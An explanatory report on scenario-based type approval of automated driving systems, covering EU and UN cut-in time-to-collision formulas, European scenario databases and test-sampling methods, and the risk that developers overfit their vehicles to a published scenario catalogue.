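# Approving automated vehicles by scenario catalogue, and the risk of overfitting to the catalogue

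## Background: vehicle approval, scenarios and overfitting

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. In the European Union and many countries outside it, a public authority must approve such a system before its manufacturer can sell it. The authority reads the manufacturer's safety documents, audits its processes, and checks how the vehicle behaves in traffic scenarios that the rules describe in advance, such as the car ahead braking hard, a pedestrian stepping into the road, or another driver moving into the gap in front. A scenario catalogue is a finite list of scenarios that an authority uses to judge a system.

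Engineers call it a cut-in when a driver moves into the gap in front of another vehicle. For example, an automated vehicle is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h when a car doing 60 km/h in the next lane moves into its lane 20 metres ahead. The gap shrinks by about 11 metres every second, so the two will collide in 1.8 seconds unless somebody brakes or steers. This is the time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until impact if both road users keep their present speed and path.

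For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) draws a line through cases like this one. Once the other car is more than 30 cm into the lane, the ADS must avoid a collision if the TTC is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the hardest braking the rule assumes, ρ the time the system needs to start braking, and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. The term v/(2β) is simple stopping physics. Steady braking removes the speed difference in v/β seconds, and because the closing speed falls evenly to zero, the vehicle uses up only half the gap it would otherwise have covered in that time. For ordinary vehicles the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 s and τ at 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 40 km/h the line then falls at 1.18 seconds, a gap of about 13 metres. The car in the example left 20 metres,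 so a collision would count as a failure. Had it left 10, the rule would not demand avoidance. A vehicle with standing passengers cannot brake as hard, and its threshold at the same closing speed is 2.47 seconds. The duty also lapses if the other car came into view less than 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

All of these numbers are public. A developer knows them long before the vehicle reaches a test track.

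### Who approves a vehicle

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines type approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. One approval covers every car that the manufacturer builds to the approved design. The manufacturer applies for approval, supplies the evidence, and issues a certificate of conformity for each car it produces. The approval authority is a public body of a member state and can grant, refuse or withdraw approval. It designates a test organisation, called a technical service, to carry out much of the testing and inspection.

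Under the ADS regulation, the two bodies make targeted spot checks and run tests rather than repeat everything the manufacturer has done. The aim is to see whether the safety argument meets the requirements and whether the manufacturer built what the documents describe. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life. Scenarios are only one part of the assessment, which also covers the safety concept, the credibility of any simulations, the reporting of data after sale, and the safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's audited processes for finding and controlling risk. Still, according to the regulation's preamble, the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios".

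In the United States, unlike in Europe, no authority approves a car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues safety standards, and the manufacturer certifies its own compliance, with a legal duty of "reasonable care", as NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains. Once cars are on sale, NHTSA buys new ones from dealerships and pays independent laboratories to test them, so the tests cover the product that customers get. This programme dates from 1968, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office.

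Both systems are now adjusting to automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for ADS in June 2026. Draft UN Regulation 185 is meant for countries with type approval. It is not yet law, because governments have six months to object under the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July. A parallel global technical regulation suits countries with either system, although it does not by itself change American law, according to a law firm's briefing, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The drafters have made the rules less dependent on fixed tests. In session reports that appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria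 than on the safety management system, the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and in-service monitoring (collecting evidence on how approved vehicles behave on the road).

### From a sentence to a test

Why bother with scenarios at all, when one could simply drive the vehicle until the statistics prove it safe? The distance would be impracticably large, as Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, observe. Scenarios let a tester go straight to the moments that matter, provided that everyone means the same thing by the word. Most of the field uses three levels of description from Menzel and colleagues (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The cut-in looks like this at each of them:

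| Level | What it fixes | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | The events, in words | On a motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the automated vehicle's lane, just ahead of it |
| Logical scenario | The parameters and their ranges | Automated vehicle at 60–130 km/h; closing speed 10–60 km/h; gap 5–60 m; sideways speed of the other car 0.5–2 m/s |
| Concrete scenario | One exact value for each parameter | 100 km/h; 40 km/h; 20 m; 1 m/s |

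The range of closing speeds matches the one for which the EU regulation tabulates its thresholds. The other ranges are illustrative.

Only the concrete scenario can be run on a track or in a simulator. It describes only the traffic around the automated vehicle. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a collection of concrete scenarios drawn from recorded motorway traffic, makes the point that the vehicle's own behaviour is left open. A concrete scenario becomes a test case when it is given criteria for passing and failing.

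A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. Ten values for each of the four parameters above give 10,000 combinations, and three more parameters, such as rain, light and the other car's size, bring the total to ten million. Somebody has to choose which to run, and Neurohr and colleagues note that any such choice leaves gaps in which a safety violation can go undiscovered. Testers usually assume that the vehicle will behave similarly between tested values, so if it copes at 20 metres and at 22, it will cope at 21. That assumption is reasonable for braking physics but much less so for machine-learned perception, where a slight change in the image can change how the software classifies an object.

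How easily developers can overfit to a catalogue depends a good deal on how specific its scenarios are. If the catalogue lists concrete scenarios, developers know the exact tests in advance. Logical scenarios are harder to prepare for narrowly because they specify only the type of situation and leave the tester some freedom to choose the details.

### The conditions of use

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate. One system's ODD might be motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h, while another's might be a single bus depot. The manufacturer defines the ODD, and the ADS has to detect when it reaches the limits and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The EU regulation applies its listed scenarios only where they are relevant to the ODD, so a shuttle confined to a depot need not be tested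 on a motorway cut-in. A narrow ODD reduces both the number of scenarios that apply and the range of unexpected situations the vehicle could meet.

The boundary is less clear than it sounds. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, points out that an ODD is itself a space of scenarios. An ODD described in words covers more than one described in measured parameters. For example, "light rain" includes conditions that a range of millimetres per hour may miss. The review lists this mismatch as a major source of faulty specifications.

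EU law sorts scenarios within the ODD into three kinds. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations without criticality, such as a car merging 60 metres ahead at nearly the same speed. Critical scenarios involve edge cases or weaknesses of the system that call for emergency action, such as the same merge at 20 metres with a 40 km/h speed difference, or a milder merge with low sun glaring into the cameras. In failure scenarios, a component breaks, such as a radar that fails as the other car crosses the line. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added a separate test list for automated valet parking but did not change these definitions.

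### Known and unknown hazards

An automated vehicle can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. For example, a working camera can fail to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The industry standard ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour by the system.

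| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cut-in with a long gap, which the vehicle handles by easing off | A cut-in under low sun, in which engineers have seen the camera lose the other car |
| **Unknown** | Odd traffic that nobody has described and that the vehicle would handle anyway | No example is possible in advance; it turns up later, in an accident report |

The classification depends on the system. The low-sun cut-in may be hazardous for a vehicle that relies on cameras and harmless for one that also has radar. Engineers empty the known-hazardous box by fixing the problems they find there. They shrink the unknown-hazardous box by searching for hazardous scenarios, which DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), a methodological paper from the French transport ministry, presents as the purpose of generating scenarios. The search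 has no natural end because traffic keeps changing. Neurohr and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, and human drivers who change their habits around automated cars.

A catalogue belongs in the top row because people can only list what they know, but being listed is not quite the same as being known. A manufacturer may know of a hazard that the official catalogue omits. A listed logical scenario may also contain an unknown hazard, such as a combination of speed, gap and light that no one has tried and at which the system fails. An unlisted situation, one that occurs in use but matches no scenario in the catalogue, may therefore be known or unknown to the people who built the car.

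### Overfitting

Overfitting is a term from statistics and machine learning. A developer fits a model to training data, which are examples with known answers, and then measures its errors on test data that were not used in the fitting. The model overfits when further fitting improves its results more on the training data than on fresh examples. For example, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements and miss the eleventh widely, because its bends follow the noise. Test data reveal this only as long as nobody uses them to make choices about the model. A developer who tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score has started to fit the test data too, even without training on them.

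When a certification list is published, developers practise on the same scenarios that are used to test their vehicles. Overfitting to the catalogue means improving results on the listed tests by more than performance improves in other situations. Suppose a year of work raises a vehicle's pass rate from 90 to 99 per cent on the listed cut-ins, but from 90 to 92 per cent on comparable unlisted ones. The vehicle is safer, but seven of the nine percentage points gained do not carry over to the unlisted cut-ins, so anyone who reads the score as a measure of safety will overestimate the progress. If the pass rate on unlisted cut-ins had instead fallen from 90 to 88 per cent, the score would have risen even though the vehicle had got worse.

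In this definition, "comparable" situations are unlisted ones of similar difficulty, which somebody first has to find. Catalogues lean towards hard cases, and better emergency braking will improve results on hard cases far more than it improves an average over ordinary driving, where emergencies are rare. That difference alone would not be a sign of overfitting. The definition also doesn't require a system that learns from data. Engineers who adjust a braking rule by hand, run the listed tests and adjust it again can overfit too.

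Discussions of the subject often confuse fraud, tuning to the test, and honest engineering guided by a test. A manufacturer commits fraud if it falsifies results or builds the vehicle to behave differently under test, for instance with software that recognises the coordinates of the proving ground and doubles the following distance there. A manufacturer that tunes to the test runs the same software on the track and on the road, but its developers concentrate on passing the listed tests. They might set the emergency brake to trigger just above the published time-to-collision (TTC) threshold for targets shaped like the test dummy, and leave unfixed a weakness with overhanging loads that no listed test would reveal.

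The same failed test can also lead to honest engineering. A team sees the vehicle brake late in the cut-in, traces the delay to software that ignores other cars until they cross the lane marking, and rewrites it to track cars in neighbouring lanes from the start. The vehicle then does better in the listed scenario and also responds better to merging lorries and drifting drivers. NHTSA intends its published laboratory procedures to be used this way. It invites manufacturers to take them as a guide, preferably with more stringent tests of their own, and warns that a manufacturer who tests only what the procedures describe has no guarantee of complying with the standard, because the procedures may be less strict than the standard.

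Tuning and engineering differ in how far an improvement carries over to scenarios outside the catalogue. Intent is a poor guide to this, because an engineer can sincerely believe that a narrow fix is a general one. The catalogue score does not measure it either, but it can be measured with a held-out test, whose content the developer has not seen and cannot tune against.

DGITM likens a short list of fixed scenarios to the driving licence exam, which laypeople can understand and which also consists of a few standard manoeuvres. Human candidates practise those manoeuvres too, and examiners pass them on the assumption that someone who can park and merge in the exam has the eyesight and judgement to handle other situations. For an automated vehicle, that assumption needs evidence. This raises the questions of how an approved vehicle behaves in situations outside the list and what a pass still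 proves once every developer knows the tests.

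## How scenario databases are built and how test cases are drawn from them

Test cases such as the 20-metre cut-in usually come from a scenario database, a searchable collection of scenarios that engineers have extracted from traffic recordings or written from expert knowledge. The scenarios in the database limit what a test can contain. The selection method matters nearly as much, since engineers can draw ten easy tests or ten impossible ones from the same database.

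### From a recording to a stored scenario

The Dutch research organisation TNO runs a database called StreetWise, which de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues describe in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Their account is detailed enough to trace a single cut-in from the road into the database.

Building a scenario database starts with driving a sensor-equipped car along a motorway. StreetWise takes in a list of objects rather than the raw images. Each object has an identity number, a type (car, lorry, pedestrian) and a position, speed and heading over time. The list needs about a hundredth of the storage space, and the analysis does not depend on the make of sensor. A map supplies lanes and speed limits, and weather records supply rain. Some recordings come from drones instead. A drone above a junction films every vehicle, so analysts can treat each in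 turn as the automated vehicle, whereas a car with only forward-looking sensors misses much of the traffic approaching from the side.

Software then cuts the tracks into activities, such as "keeping speed", "decelerating" or "changing lane to the left", and searches for combinations of them. If a neighbouring car changes lane and is then directly ahead of the recording car, the software labels the event a cut-in. One stretch of road can yield several overlapping scenarios. When a car overtakes the recording car inside a tunnel and pulls in ahead, StreetWise finds five: a car behind leaving the lane, an overtake, a drive through a tunnel, a cut-in, and a gap opening in front.

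Software can extract scenarios from recorded traffic in large numbers. *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (2023) reports 215,090 scenarios in three categories from part of a dataset released by the robotaxi company Waymo. In *scenario.center*, Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024) processed 13,499 trajectories from four urban junctions and found 59,253 "base scenarios", each describing how two road users relate to each other over a short period. They checked 150 of these by hand and found no errors. That result is still compatible with an error rate of about 2 per cent, or some 1,200 wrong labels. The check also could not reveal scenarios that the software had missed, because it covered only those the software had found.

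The next step reduces the cut-in to a few parameter values, such as the gap and the closing speed. With thousands of cut-ins in the store, analysts can fit a probability distribution to these values and count how many cut-ins a driver meets per hour, which they call the exposure. The two together give a way to set the limits of a logical scenario. De Gelder and colleagues choose a rate ε below which an event no longer counts as reasonably foreseeable, and look for the range of values that satisfies

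E × (1 − p) = ε

where E is the exposure and p the share of cut-ins that fall inside the range. If drivers meet two cut-ins an hour and ε is one event per thousand hours, the range must contain 99.95 per cent of all cut-ins. The remaining one in 2,000 is then outside the catalogue by design.

Few recordings contain values that extreme. Analysts can use extreme value theory, which fits a separate curve to the values above a high threshold, but the position of the limit still depends on a few unusual drivers.

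### What recordings and experts each miss

Recordings provide realistic values and frequencies but capture rare events poorly, because the variety of traffic has a heavy tail. De Gelder and colleagues note that a vehicle may still meet a scenario for the first time after millions of kilometres.

A second, less obvious gap is that mining software finds only the categories for which somebody has written a detection rule. StreetWise can detect dozens of categories automatically, but many others exist only as a description or a video clip. A loose horse on the motorway may therefore be recorded but missing from the database.

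Knowledge-based scenarios come from people who reason about what could happen. DGITM lists four kinds of source for the French framework: the design of the system, accidents, risk analysis, and notable events in ordinary driving. An engineer working through a risk analysis can describe a mattress falling off a lorry even if no one has recorded it happening, but doesn't know how often it happens or which speeds and distances are realistic. When they appeared, the lane-keeping rules in UN Regulation 157 likewise described scenarios without all the parameter values that a test needs. *The ConScenD Dataset* took the missing values from motorway recordings, in which it found more than 340 matching cases.

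Crash reports describe real events and usually record the injuries, which ordinary recordings rarely contain. An analyst takes the manoeuvre, road layout and estimated speeds from the report, and can then process the crash in the same way as a recorded cut-in. But crash reports cover only the occasions on which drivers failed, so they don't show how many others met the same situation and braked in time. They will also contain few situations that people handle without thinking but software handles badly, such as a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van.

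TNO combines the sources, for instance by placing a rare feature from one recorded scenario into another. This fills some gaps between known cases, but somebody still has to think of the combination.

### From the store to a test

An assessor begins by searching the database for scenarios that fit the system's ODD. *A Reproducible Reference Architecture for Automated Driving Scenario Databases* (2026) describes a two-stage search in which the database first matches labels such as "motorway" and "cut-in", then applies numerical limits such as a maximum speed. Users of the database that Schuldes and colleagues built can also search for sequences, such as a car that follows a cyclist and immediately afterwards closes in on one.

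The simplest test replays a recording in a simulator, with the system under test in place of the original driver. This works only as long as the system does what the driver did. If it brakes where the driver did not, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and runs into it. The assessor learns nothing about the system from that collision. Schuldes and colleagues therefore let a driver model control the other cars when such a conflict arises. Alternatively, they discard the recording and build a new scenario from parameter values, which may be combined in a way that nobody has recorded.

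Each test is then run in simulation, on a track or on a public road. Simulation can cover thousands of cut-ins quickly and without danger, but its results are only as good as its models of sensors, tyres and other drivers. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) propose using physical tests to validate and complement the simulated ones. On a track, a robot-driven target can repeat a few of the same cut-ins with a real vehicle. But track tests simplify real events. An emergency-braking test by the consumer organisation Euro NCAP usually has one car and one collision partner, even if the real event involved several vehicles. On a public road, the assessor has to drive until a cut-in happens and then work out which stored scenario it resembles.

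In June 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, which sets out a common procedure for this work. The user starts with a set of scenarios and relates it to the system's requirements, its ODD and the aim of the test. The user then selects scenarios, ranks them, and extends them into test cases, each with inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. After the run, the user compares the test as executed with the test as specified, because a simulated car that should have cut in at 20 metres may have done so at 24. The user also checks whether the simulation was valid and how likely the executed scenario is in real traffic.

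Exposure, criticality and complexity help rank the scenarios. Exposure is the probability that a scenario occurs. Criticality reflects the number and weight of its risk factors, and ISO suggests measuring it by a weighted sum of the expected time to collision (TTC) and the expected speed difference at impact. Complexity reflects how many factors, such as rain, dense traffic or a fourth lane, multiply the possible combinations. The method for sorting tests by several criteria at once is in an informative, and therefore non-binding, annex, so two laboratories could both follow the standard and test the same vehicle on quite different cut-ins.

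### How the sampling rule changes the tests

For illustration, suppose an assessor has records of 1,000 cut-ins in five groups and can run ten tests. The assessor could allocate the tests by one of three rules. The first allocates them in proportion to each group's frequency. The second weights frequency by the square of the closing speed, because crash energy grows with that square. The third uses severity alone and assigns all ten to the group with the highest closing speed.

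| Gap and closing speed | TTC | Cut-ins per 1,000 | Tests by frequency | Tests by frequency × energy | Tests by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m, 10 km/h | 18 s | 700 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 m, 20 km/h | 5.4 s | 200 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 m, 40 km/h | 1.8 s | 90 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 m, 60 km/h | 1.8 s | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 m, 60 km/h | 0.6 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A vehicle that copes with the first three groups and crashes in the other two passes all ten tests under the frequency rule, nine under the mixed rule and none under the severity rule, although its behaviour on the road is the same in each case. If it meets two cut-ins an hour and crashes in ten of every thousand, it will have a collision about once every 50 hours.

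De Gelder and colleagues' StreetWise method arrives at such a rate by weighting each simulated result by how often its scenario occurs:

risk = E × Σ (share of cut-ins × crash or no crash × probability of injury)

The sum runs over all groups, and for continuous parameters it becomes an integral. With this formula, an assessor can concentrate the tests on dangerous cases and correct for that choice afterwards. A pass rate without this correction means little to a reader who doesn't know how the test cases were sampled.

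Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, propose that a single collision should fail the whole system if all the other road users behaved reasonably. If any of them behaved unreasonably, they would score the severity of the outcome and judge the system across many tests.

Testers also commonly choose cases at the edges of a range. With the ranges of the earlier example, gaps of 5 to 60 metres and closing speeds of 10 to 60 km/h, the four corners have TTCs of 21.6, 3.6, 1.8 and 0.3 seconds. The first three are well above the threshold at which the EU regulation requires the vehicle to avoid a collision. The fourth is far below it, and hardly any vehicle could brake in time. The extreme values are therefore rather uninformative tests of braking. A case just above the threshold is more informative, such as a gap of 14 metres at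 40 km/h, where the TTC is 1.26 seconds and the threshold is 1.18. A vehicle with slow detection or weak brakes would fail this test.

That test also has a drawback, because developers can predict it. If test cases are instead drawn at random in proportion to how often they occur, developers can't predict individual cases, but almost all of the cases are easy.

Assessors also have to decide what they mean by severe. The cut-in at 30 metres and 60 km/h is worse than the one at 20 metres and 40 km/h by closing speed, but the two are equal by TTC. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), sorts measures of criticality into five families, based on trajectories, manoeuvres, energy, uncertainty and combinations of these, and finds none that suits every scenario. Op den Camp and de Gelder advise testing common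 scenarios as well as challenging ones, to see how a system performs across its whole ODD.

### The main European databases

Germany's PEGASUS project popularised the use of scenario databases to evaluate automated driving, according to Schuldes and colleagues. It recorded motorway traffic and described encounters with a common set of parameters, so that cut-ins from different recordings could go into a single distribution. Its successor, the VVM project, helped to fund scenario.center at RWTH Aachen University, which extends the approach to towns. Schuldes and colleagues compare five databases against a list of features they chose themselves, and credit only their own with all of them. One of those features, a common set of parameters, matters a good deal for sampling, because without it nobody can say how frequent a 20-metre cut-in is across the whole database.

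TNO built StreetWise as a tool for estimating risk rather than a plain test library, so it covers everyday driving as well as dangerous moments.

The two British projects aim more directly at approval. MUSICC, which Myers and Saigol helped to develop at the innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, was a proof of concept for type approval. It stores each scenario with the probabilities of its parameter values and can generate concrete tests from them automatically. Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick launched with the company Deepen AI, relies on contributions from its founders and members. It labels each scenario by ODD and hazard level (Safety Pool, 2021). Schuldes and colleagues point out that Safety Pool cannot merge two scenarios of the same type into one distribution, which makes it harder to sample by frequency.

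In France, the MOSAR project produced a list of possible manoeuvres that DGITM uses to add detail to its scenario descriptions. The related Moove project led to ADScene, a library of motorway scenarios in which software fills in the parameter distributions from recordings. French carmakers are closely involved, and ADScene also has its own accident classification, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the European Union's research website.

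### Searching several databases at once

Each of these databases has its own format and covers a limited area. An assessor of a car that will drive from Rotterdam to Lyon would have to search several and translate the results. The EU-funded SUNRISE project, which ran from September 2022 to August 2025, built a layer that does both. The existing databases stay with their owners and supply most of the content. According to the final results on CORDIS, the user sends one query, each database returns results through a common interface, and the user can allocate the selected scenarios to different test environments.

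A second project, SYNERGIES, is extending the layer. According to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, it has 28 partners and an €18.6 million budget, and runs until May 2027. CCAM, the European partnership for automated mobility, announced that the project plans to include Safety Pool, ADScene, StreetWise and data from several research projects. In July 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *SYNERGIES Platform Goes Live* (2026) reported the first public release, with a second to follow within months. The platform combines a "Scenario Dataspace" for searching with a marketplace for tools and datasets.

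SYNERGIES is also adding measures of how well a selection covers an ODD, and a record of each search. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, the record will be detailed enough to reconstruct the search. An auditor can then check that a manufacturer did not leave out awkward cases. But a manufacturer who enters the same ODD as the assessor may also receive much the same selection.

### Who can read the databases

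The counts in the table are not comparable because a scenario in scenario.center is one event from a recording, while Safety Pool's entries are logical scenarios, according to its *FAQ* (2021). The size of the Safety Pool library comes from the University of Warwick's *Facilities and Equipment* page.

| Database | Size or status | Access |
|---|---|---|
| scenario.center | 59,253 base scenarios from one dataset (2024) | Public demonstration version |
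| StreetWise | Automatic detection of dozens of categories (2024) | TNO's web and programming interfaces |
| Safety Pool | More than 270,000 scenarios; over 150 organisations signed up | Credits, which users earn by contributing |
| MUSICC | Proof of concept; trial users from over 50 organisations (2020) | Open-source software |
| ADScene | Logical motorway scenarios, plus accident data | Personal accounts; architecture confidential |
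| SYNERGIES platform | First public release (2026) | Developers, researchers and public authorities |

The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Safety Pool scores each contribution for how original and valid it is, and that companies can spend the resulting credits on access to other scenarios. This gives developers a reason to share the strange cases that a common library most needs, and it also gives the most active contributors access to the most scenarios.

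The University of Warwick says that British regulators will use Safety Pool for type approval. At the launch in 2021, the university invited governments to join and developers to test their systems on the same scenarios (University of Warwick, 2021). If developers and assessors use the same scenarios, the assessor's tests are not held out from development. The size of the database offers little protection. If one simulated run takes a minute, a developer with 100 computers can run 270,000 scenarios in less than two days, and run them again after every change to the software.

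Drawing the exact values at random helps only a little, since developers can still tune the system to the ranges in the shared database. For a held-out test, the assessor would need scenarios that have never been in that database. Withholding scenarios has drawbacks, however. De Gelder and colleagues argue that no single organisation can collect enough scenarios for an ODD that spans several countries, and developers cannot use secret scenarios to find faults before their cars reach the road.

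## How UN Regulation 157 tests a lane-keeping system

An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) drives a car along a motorway while a human at the wheel may look away but must be ready to take over. UN Regulation 157 sets the approval rules for these systems, and was the first UN regulation for a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a journey. It combines a published list of scenarios with formulas and model drivers, which are used to judge whether the system should have avoided a collision. Researchers have since compared the model drivers with real drivers.

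### Scope, history and the cars that used it

According to the United Nations treaty record, Regulation 157 is dated 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021. The record lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited the system to traffic jams. According to the amendment history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the scope widened to goods vehicles in June 2022. An amendment of 4 January 2023 raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Further amendments followed, the latest in January 2026. The figures below come from the January 2023 version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023).

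An ALKS may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be belted in and available, and the system checks availability through signs such as blinking or head movements. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a warning for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't react, the system begins to bring the car to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the warning. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, so that it doesn't have to stop in the middle of a fast motorway.

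Two carmakers put such systems on sale in Germany. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in the S-Class and EQS in 2022, and BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, a €6,000 option for the 7 Series that worked up to 60 km/h. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that no other cars offered this level of automation, and that BMW was withdrawing it with the April 2026 facelift because customers saw limited benefit and few ordered it. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) also cited the technology's cost. Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany had risen to 95 km/h, but S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop it from the facelifted S-Class and EQS as well. Mercedes told WardsAuto that its engineers would instead work on a future system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph), the regulation's upper limit.

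The rules have outlasted the first products, and so few cars were sold that there is little road experience for checking whether the tests predict safety.

### Which collisions count against the system

The central requirement is that the active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Foreseeability depends on how often something happens, and the rate ε in TNO's StreetWise method is one way to quantify it. The regulation's standard for preventability is a competent and careful human driver.

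UN Regulation 157 directly specifies what the system must do in some cases. The system must stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed. It must not hit a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and taken away the safety distance. At up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. A formula sets the requirement for vehicles that cut in.

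For other conditions, paragraph 5.2.7 requires the system to minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. Annex 3 contains two computer models of such a driver as guidance, which an approval authority doesn't have to use.

The annex applies the models to cut-ins and to two other critical scenarios:

- In a cut-out, the car ahead suddenly leaves the lane and reveals a stationary or slower vehicle that it had been hiding.
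- In a deceleration, the car ahead brakes hard.

An engineer classifies a concrete scenario by simulating it with the model driver. If the model driver avoids the crash, the collision counts as preventable, and the ALKS should avoid it too. Otherwise, the collision counts as unpreventable, though the drafters expected an ALKS to avoid some of these as well, since a computer can react faster than a person.

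### The cut-in formula, worked by hand

Under paragraph 5.2.5.2, the system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if the time to collision (TTC) is greater than

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. The 30 cm mark and the minimum of 0.72 seconds in view are the same as in the EU regulation, but here the other car must also be slower and keep a constant speed.

At a closing speed of 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), the gap shrinks by 2.9 metres during the 0.35-second delay. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes 1.39 seconds and another 5.8 metres to remove the speed difference. The vehicle therefore needs a gap of 8.7 metres, which corresponds to a time to collision (TTC) of 1.04 seconds.

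The European Union's rule for fully automated vehicles, v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2, has the same structure. At this closing speed its threshold is 0.69 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, or 7.9 metres. The EU threshold is 0.1 seconds shorter than the UN one at every closing speed. If the brakes take the same 0.3 seconds to reach full force in both, the UN rule allows the system 0.2 seconds to start braking and the EU rule allows 0.1.

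| Closing speed | UN Regulation 157 | EU rule for fully automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s (1.6 m) | 0.48 s (1.3 m) |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s (8.7 m) | 0.94 s (7.9 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s (14.2 m) | 1.18 s (13.1 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s (29.0 m) | 1.64 s (27.3 m) |

The 14-metre cut-in at 40 km/h from the discussion of sampling has a TTC of 1.26 seconds, which falls between the UN and EU thresholds. A driverless shuttle that hits the other car in this cut-in fails the EU rule. An ALKS in the same crash does not breach the UN formula, although it still has a general duty to avoid any collision it safely can.

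The formula applies only if the vehicle cutting in keeps a constant speed, but a driver who squeezes into a gap often brakes straight afterwards because traffic ahead is slow. In that case, the authority has to judge the system against the competent and careful driver instead.

### The first model driver

The first model driver can brake but not steer, and it follows a fixed sequence. It ignores the other car as long as that car's centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its lane, since all drivers wander a little. Beyond that, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. It brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds. Deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

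How well this driver copes depends heavily on how fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and a 1.8-metre-wide car starts in the middle of its lane and moves across at a steady 1 m/s. It passes the 0.375-metre limit after 0.375 seconds and reaches the point 30 cm inside the new lane after 1.15 seconds. The model driver starts to brake 1.15 seconds after the car passes the limit, which is 0.375 seconds after it reaches the 30 cm point.

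At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by 3.1 metres during those 0.375 seconds, by 4.5 metres while the braking force builds up, and by 2.4 metres under full braking. The model driver needs 10.1 metres in all.

| Sideways speed of the other car | When the model driver starts to brake | Smallest gap without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 s before the 30 cm point | 3.6 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.38 s after it | 10.1 m |
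| 1.5 m/s | 0.63 s after it | 12.2 m |

Each gap is the distance that would remain at the 30 cm point if the automated car had not yet braked. The formula in paragraph 5.2.5.2 gives 8.7 metres in all three rows. The formula is therefore stricter than the model driver for brisk cut-ins and more lenient for slow ones. The two match at a sideways speed of about 0.8 m/s. This calculation leaves out that the model driver may brake slightly harder, at 0.85 g, once the two cars overlap fully.

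### The second model driver

The second model driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, anticipates danger. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The model brakes harder as that value rises.

The model first checks whether the two paths are likely to cross. It estimates how long the other car will take to close the sideways distance between them, and how long its own car will take to overtake the other completely. If the first time is shorter than the second plus 0.1 seconds, it goes on to look at the gap, using two distances:

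safe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

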